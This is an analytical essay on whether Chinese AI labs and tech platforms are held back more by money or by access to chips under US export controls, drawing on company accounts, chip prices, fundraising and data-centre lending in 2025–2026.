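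Both statements served Liang's interests in 2024, when he wanted to hire researchers and wasn't looking for investors. Saying that DeepSeek had plenty of money made it sound like a safe place to work, and blaming the embargo gave him an excuse if its models fell behind. But blaming the embargo also worked against him, because it gave Washington a reason to think the controls were working. If he had only wanted them lifted, he would have done better to call them useless.

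At the investor meeting he needed to show that money would help, since he could hardly have asked for 50 billion yuan to expand if chips were unavailable at any price. He told investors that DeepSeek was 12 to 18 months behind the leading American companies but got comparable results with about a twentieth of their computing power, and that it aimed to cut the lag to between three and six months. This was a good pitch because it presented the lag as something resources could fix. Most outside tests show a shorter lag, with the best Chinese models four to eight months behind.

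He told investors in the meeting that the government wouldn't give him "a single cent", but he plainly didn't mean it literally, since a state AI fund was putting 980 million yuan into the same round. ChinaTalk reads the remark as a way of assuring investors that DeepSeek would manage its finances soundly.

His remarks about the chip shortage deserve more trust than those about money, because they went against his interests at the meeting. Hearing that DeepSeek will struggle to spend 20 billion yuan a year gives investors a reason to invest less.

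### What DeepSeek's case can't show

DeepSeek is a poor guide to whether money limits Chinese labs, because its founder, Liang, had already made a fortune in finance and the lab never needed to ask for funding. Liang could say money wasn't the problem partly because he already had it.

Moonshot had no hedge fund behind it and had to persuade investors. When it began raising money in June 2026, interest was weak. Caijing reports that some middlemen spent days trying to sell shares without finding a buyer. It also reports that existing shares sold at a valuation of $18 billion, little more than half of what investors accepted in July, after Kimi K3 came out. DeepSeek and Moonshot faced the same export controls that summer, but only Moonshot had trouble raising money.

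Moonshot's experience also makes it harder to tell whether chips or money is the limit. It needed chips to train a strong model, and it needed a strong model to attract investors. A lab that can't get chips may therefore run short of money too, and its accounts would make it look as if money had been the problem from the start.

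## Money or chips: evidence from spending, prices and fundraising

DeepSeek's founder could pay for its early research himself, so what limited DeepSeek may not have limited other companies. There is also evidence from other Chinese companies' accounts, the prices they pay for chips, and their dealings with lenders and shareholders. A simple model helps predict how that evidence should look under a shortage of chips or a shortage of money.

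### A lab with a budget

Suppose a lab is willing to spend a budget M on chips. Each chip costs p, and sellers will part with at most Q of them. The lab can afford M/p chips, so it gets:

chips = the smaller of M/p and Q

Lab A, one of the three imaginary labs, is limited by the number of chips for sale (Q), because it could afford 10,000 but found only 6,000. The other two are limited by the number of chips they can afford (M/p, or budget divided by price), because Lab B faced an inflated price and Lab C had a small budget.

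| | Lab A: too few chips for sale | Lab B: inflated price | Lab C: too little money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unspent chip budget | M − pQ | None | None |
| Price | About the ordinary one | Above the ordinary one | About the ordinary one |
| Unsold or idle chips | None | None | Some |
| Extra chips from new funding F | None | F/p, at the inflated price | F/p, at the ordinary price |

Labs also compete with one another for chips, so the effect of new funding depends on whether rivals raise money too. Suppose three labs with $300 million each bid for 18,000 chips. The price settles at $900 million ÷ 18,000 = $50,000, and each lab gets 6,000. If one lab raises another $60 million, the price rises to about $53,300. That lab then gets 6,750 chips and the other two get 5,625 each. If all three raise $60 million, the price rises to $60,000 and each still gets 6,000.

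Money can limit each Chinese lab even when chips limit the country as a whole, because a lab that spends new funding on chips may only be getting ones that would otherwise have gone to its rivals.

M is the amount a company is willing to spend on chips, which can be much less than the cash it holds. A rich company that expects poor returns from AI has a small M.

### What the two countries' companies spend

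*Artificial intelligence U.S. vs. China*, by the investment firm Capital Group, gives estimates of capital expenditure by large technology companies in both countries. The figures are as of July 2026, so those for 2026 are partly forecasts.

| | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure, 2025 | $425 billion | $57 billion | 7.5 |
| Capital expenditure, 2026 | $791 billion | $118 billion | 6.7 |
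| Private investment in AI, 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | 23 |

The American total for 2026 looks plausible. In February, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft alone forecast spending about $650 billion for the year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech to Spend $650 Billion This Year as AI Race Intensifies* (2026). Capital expenditure includes buildings and other equipment as well as chips, and it excludes what Chinese companies pay to rent chips abroad.

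The figures for private investment in AI companies come from Stanford University's AI Index. According to the index, as reported in The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026), they probably understate Chinese spending because much of the government's money goes through state funds that databases of private deals don't cover.

The ratio of 23 is also out of date. Chinese AI start-ups raised more than $16.2 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to *China's AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment* (Lee, 2026). That is more than Stanford's total for China in all of 2025, though the two counts use different methods. In the same quarter, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI raised about $172 billion, more than ten times as much.

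Beijing has reportedly considered spending 2 trillion yuan over five years on a national network of AI data centres. That would be about $59 billion a year, half of what the Chinese companies in Capital Group's estimate will invest in 2026.

### What Chinese buyers pay

The AI Futures Project tentatively estimates that computing power costs Chinese companies about 60% more than it would without the controls, but it shows no calculation for this figure. Prices in actual deals vary widely, depending on how the buyer gets the chips and what it needs them for.

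| Purchase | Price for Chinese buyers | Comparison | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggled Nvidia chips, one broker | $48,000 | $37,500 from the manufacturer | 1.3 |
| Smuggled Nvidia chips, another broker | $51,500 | $25,000 from the manufacturer | 2.1 |
| Nvidia B200s rented in Japan | $1.80 an hour | No obvious premium | About 1 |
| Nvidia H20, per H100 of arithmetic | $80,000 | $30,000 for an H100 | 2.7 |
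| Huawei 950DT, per H100 of arithmetic | $74,000 | $16,000 with Nvidia's B300 | 4.6 |
| Huawei 950DT, per terabyte a second of memory bandwidth | $9,250 | $5,000 with Nvidia's B300 | 1.9 |

The H20 was a bargain for generating text. It cost about $3,000 for each terabyte per second of memory bandwidth, a third as much as the H100.

ChinaTalk's count of China's chips makes it possible to check whether 60% is a sensible average. Suppose rented chips and the older legal imports cost the ordinary price, smuggled chips 1.75 times as much, H20s 2.7 times and Chinese-made chips twice as much. (The AI Futures Project notes that Huawei's 384-chip system needs about twice as much silicon as Nvidia's server for the same performance.) In thousands of H100-equivalents:

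(1,026 × 1 + 218 × 1 + 452 × 1.75 + 245 × 2.7 + 904 × 2) ÷ 2,845 ≈ 1.6

The match is partly luck, since the multiple for Chinese chips is a guess. Using Huawei's asking price for the 950DT in late 2026 instead, the average would be 2.4. Cheap rental abroad also held the average down. If Chinese companies lost all of it, the average would rise from 1.6 to 1.9, even if no seller raised a price. The November rule on renting abroad therefore probably makes computing power more expensive for them as well as scarcer.

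### Splitting the gap

According to the AI Futures Project, Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much on AI chips as American companies in 2025. If each unit of computing power also cost them 1.6 times as much, they got less than a sixth as much of it:

4 × 1.6 = 6.4

Because the two gaps multiply, logarithms are the fair way to divide up the total:

log 4 ÷ log 6.4 ≈ 0.75

By this method, lower spending accounts for three quarters of the gap in new computing power and higher prices for one quarter. The next table repeats the calculation with other figures, using capital expenditure as a rough stand-in for spending on chips.

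| Spending gap | Price gap | Compute gap | Share due to spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (AI Futures Project, 2025) | 1.6 | 6.4 | 75% |
| 7.5 (Capital Group, 2025) | 1.6 | 12 | 81% |
| 6.7 (Capital Group, 2026) | 1.6 | 11 | 80% |
| 6.7 (Capital Group, 2026) | 4.6 (Huawei's 950DT) | 31 | 55% |

Spending accounts for more than half of the gap in every row, but the calculation can't show why Chinese companies spent less, so it can't establish that they mainly lack money. For example, an American lab with the same $300 million budget as Lab A, and no limit on how many chips it can buy at $30,000 each, would get 10,000 chips. Lab A gets only 6,000 at the same price, so it spends $180 million. The American lab gets 1.67 times as many chips and spends 1.67 times as much, so the method would attribute the whole gap to spending, although the two labs had equal budgets and differed only in how many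 chips they could buy.

To find the cause, one has to look at companies whose chip supply changed and see what they did with their money.

### Tencent before and after

Tencent's capital expenditure fell by 24% in the third quarter of 2025, and the company lowered its forecast for the year. On the earnings call, an analyst asked whether the reason was chip availability, a new AI strategy or lower expected demand. Tencent (2025) ruled out strategy and demand and said it was "indeed a change in terms of the AI chip availability". Nvidia sold almost no H20 chips that quarter.

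Tencent had plenty of cash at the time. It spent 19.2 billion yuan buying back its own shares, one and a half times its capital expenditure. The model predicts this kind of unspent budget for Lab A.

However, according to Sun's *Tencent Says It Has Sufficient GPUs for HunYuan Model*, the shortage held back Tencent's cloud revenue rather than its own products. If so, more chips would have helped Tencent's cloud customers before they helped its Hunyuan models. But analysts had just asked whether Tencent was investing too little, so its managers had a reason to say the model team had all the chips it needed.

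A year later the accounts looked completely different:

| Billion yuan | Third quarter of 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Profit | 64.9 | 65.1 |
| Capital expenditure | 13.0 | 81.4 |
| Free cash flow | 58.5 | −69.1 |
| Cash minus debt | 102.4 | −13.7 |

Tencent's profit had barely changed, so higher profit doesn't explain the sixfold increase in its spending. Either more chips were for sale or Tencent wanted them more, and probably both. Tencent reported in its results announcement that WorkBuddy, its AI assistant for office work, uses more than 100 trillion tokens a day. It also attributed faster cloud growth partly to the computing power it had set aside for customers, which suggests that the 2025 shortage had eased.

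Tencent's payment terms also became much worse. In 2025 it usually had 60 days to pay its server suppliers. *腾讯三季度资本开支升至814亿元，大额算力预付款拖累自由现金流* (韦, 2026) reports that free cash flow in the third quarter of 2026 would have been 16.9 billion yuan without advance payments for computing power. Those payments therefore came to 86 billion yuan, more than the quarter's capital expenditure. Buyers rarely pay that much in advance unless sellers can choose their customers.

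*腾讯称资本开支2027年仍将处于峰值，已通过国内供应链增加算力* (郑, 2026) reports that Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said equipment prices are high in 2026 and 2027 and should fall considerably by 2028. This makes Tencent look more like Lab B, which can get chips but overpays for them. But American buyers also face high memory prices, so the controls explain only part of the cost.

### Alibaba's plans

Alibaba's finances are under more strain. In the second quarter of 2026 its capital expenditure rose by 75% to 67.7 billion yuan while its net profit fell by 75%, and Lee reports that it then sold new shares for about $10.2 billion to pay for more AI development. Net profit recovered to 64.4 billion yuan in the third quarter, but only because of large gains on investments. 凤凰网's *AI生意正火，阿里却被迫重新盘算未来* (2026) gives an adjusted profit of 19.9 billion yuan. Capital expenditure was 50.5 billion yuan, two and a half times as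 much.

Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, blamed a possible cut in spending on the supply of computing power, although a company in Alibaba's position could well run into a money limit. Alibaba had planned more than 20 gigawatts of data centres worldwide by 2032. 钛媒体's *吴泳铭：建设超过20GW规模全球数据中心的目标可能下调* reports that Wu said the company might lower this target and its capital expenditure because of changes in the rules on computing power. He also said he was very confident about long-term cash flow.

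Chief executives seldom admit to being short of cash, so that last remark is weak evidence. The timing of Alibaba's plans is better evidence. Wu expects the heaviest investment in 2027 and the first half of 2028, as Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, increases production. He also warned that growth in cloud revenue could slow from 53% to between 30% and 45% before recovering to 50% or more by 2028 (Ganglani, 2026, *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips*). If money were the limit, Alibaba would have little reason to wait for T-Head to make more chips.

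### Weak returns

Lee offers another explanation for the low spending. American cloud companies can sell computing power worldwide, whereas China's internet groups earn 90% to 95% of their revenue at home. Chinese AI companies also compete fiercely on price, and few people pay for chatbots. In the model, M is small because Chinese companies expect to earn less from each chip, and lifting the controls would not change that.

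Lee's evidence includes sales figures from InnoLight, a Chinese company that makes the optical modules that connect chips in data centres. In the first half of 2026, its sales abroad more than tripled to 39.6 billion yuan, while sales in mainland China grew by only 7.7% to 2.2 billion. Export controls don't stop Chinese companies from buying Chinese optical modules, so the weak growth could mean that Chinese customers aren't interested in building data centres.

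Weak sales at InnoLight could equally mean that data centres lack chips, because a data centre that can't get chips doesn't need modules to connect them.

The large platforms' behaviour in 2026 doesn't fit very well with the theory that poor returns held back spending. WorkBuddy's revenue was running at a little over $500 million a year in November, while Tencent's capital expenditure was $12.2 billion in a single quarter. Tencent was willing to spend long before the returns arrived. Alibaba had said a year earlier that it couldn't install servers fast enough to fill its orders. Poor returns probably help explain why Chinese companies spent so much less than American ones before 2026, but no one has measured how much of the gap they account for.

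### Loans for chips abroad

When a Chinese company rents chips in Malaysia, someone else buys them first, often with borrowed money. Data-centre loans in Southeast Asia grew from almost nothing to $49 billion in two years, according to 中财网's *美AI芯片新规重挫亚洲数据中心融资 数百亿贷款骤停* (2026). Only some of this paid for chips for Chinese customers, but the total is nearly as large as the $57 billion that Chinese technology companies invested in 2025. Comparing capital expenditure therefore makes Chinese companies look shorter of money than they were.

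The November rule on renting chips abroad changed this within days. Aolani Cloud, a Singaporean company, had just begun inviting banks to join a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips that ByteDance would use in Malaysia. The Business Times' *Banks pause US$480 million chip loan tied to China's ByteDance* (2026) reports that bankers at five lenders stopped work on the loan because they feared breaking the rule. The loan would have covered up to 12,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips at $40,000 each. Without a licence, a data centre can provide Chinese customers with only about 330 of the slightly older B200s.

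ByteDance was no poorer than the week before, and neither were the banks. The money disappeared because the chips might not be available.

Lenders also held back on other projects. They delayed their review of a $6.6 billion loan to Bridge Data Centres, and one bank dropped out of a $372 million loan to Digital Halo. Together with the Aolani loan and a $300 million loan for a data centre in Thailand, these loans total about $7.8 billion. Faisal (2026), in *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans*, notes that nobody had reported a cancellation by late November. Lenders increasingly want a US export licence before they release money for chips, according to The News International's *US chip curbs trigger bank scrutiny of Asia AI data centres* (2026). If BIS grants the licences, most of the loans could go ahead.

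### Idle data centres

Many chips in China stood idle in 2025, which is hard to reconcile with a shortage. MIT Technology Review, citing Chinese publications, reported that March that up to 80% of China's newly built computing capacity was unused. The monthly rent for a server with eight H100s had fallen from a peak of about 180,000 yuan to 75,000, or roughly $1.80 per chip per hour. The model predicts this combination of idle chips and falling prices when customers lack money or interest.

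The usual reply is that much of this capacity was unsuited to training. Local governments and investors with little experience of AI had built data centres in remote regions with cheap electricity, often with small clusters, mixed types of chips or slow links. A lab can't combine such sites for one large training run. The sites are also far from the big coastal cities, so users in those cities would wait longer for answers. The number of chips that suit a lab's work can therefore be small even when the country's total is large.

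This reply works well for large training runs but less well for everything else. A single server with eight H100s is enough for small experiments and running many models. Chips for small jobs therefore don't seem to have been very scarce in early 2025, even though DeepSeek stopped selling API credit that February because it lacked servers.

By 2026 the evidence pointed to a shortage of computing capacity instead. Z.ai restricted new sign-ups, Huawei raised its prices and DeepSeek limited its free users. But low utilisation could return, because a data centre built with state money can start without paying customers. Lee names this as a risk if demand doesn't grow along with government investment.

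### Z.ai and MiniMax go public

Z.ai raised about $560 million and MiniMax about $620 million when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Computing power is the main expense for such labs. It accounted for about 70% of Z.ai's research and development budget in 2024, according to the company's listing documents. At its early 2026 rate of research and development spending, Z.ai would use up its listing proceeds in less than a year.

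Z.ai had to restrict sign-ups in February even though its listing had brought in hundreds of millions of dollars, so it was short of computing power that month, not money. But a month is too short to install many chips, and by August Z.ai was running its service on more than 100,000 Chinese-made ones. If it got a large share of these after the listing, the new money did buy chips, after a delay of a few months.

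MiniMax looks more like Lab B or Lab C. A month after raising money in July, it increased the cap on its 2026 purchases of Alibaba cloud services to $300 million. A lab that couldn't get more computing power at any price would have had no use for a higher cap. MiniMax has set aside $1.6 billion for computing and model development. If it spent all of that on renting H100s at $2 an hour, it could rent about 64,000 of them from August 2026 to the end of 2027. At the same price, its purchases from Alibaba in the first half of 2026 would have paid for fewer than 9,000.

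Chinese labs' access to money also depends on chips. After Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia in November, China Money Network reported heavy selling of Z.ai and MiniMax shares, as investors worried that Chinese labs would find it harder to get American chips. This was three days before the United States announced its rule on renting chips abroad. When its share price falls, a lab has to give up more of the company to raise the same amount. In the same week, shares in the chipmaker Cambricon were heading for a gain of about 22%.

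### Different limits for platforms and specialist labs

Chips limit most of the large platforms more than money does. Tencent had unspent cash when chips were scarce in 2025, and paid far in advance when it could get them in 2026. Alibaba ties its investment to the output of its own chip unit, and the lenders behind ByteDance's project held back because of the rule. The shortage is worst for advanced training chips, since Tencent says Chinese chips are enough to run its existing models. Baidu may be an exception, because its revenue is falling and its profit was only 2.3 billion yuan in the second quarter of 2026.

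If the controls ended and the Chinese platforms could buy unlimited chips, they would buy many more, but they would run out of money long before they matched American spending. At its third-quarter pace, Tencent would make about $39 billion in profit in a full year, or 5% of what American technology companies are investing in 2026.

For most of the period before the summer of 2026, money was a tighter limit than chips for the specialist labs. Their sales covered only a small part of their costs, and each large funding round let them plan for much more computing power. Because they were all raising money at once, some of that money probably only pushed up prices or took chips from rivals. DeepSeek was an exception because it had Liang's money from the start.

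The November rule may have made chips a tighter limit than money for the labs that train abroad. Moonshot raised $3.5 billion in July, when it could still rent Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. If its suppliers don't get licences, by February it could have more money than it can spend on the chips it wants.

MiniMax's 2026 accounts will be a good test of whether the limit is money or chips. Under the new ceiling, the company can buy about three times as much computing power from Alibaba in the second half of the year as in the first. If it spends close to $300 million on this over the year, it was still able to use new money to get chips after the rule. If it spends far less and has plenty of cash left, Alibaba probably had no more computing power to rent out.
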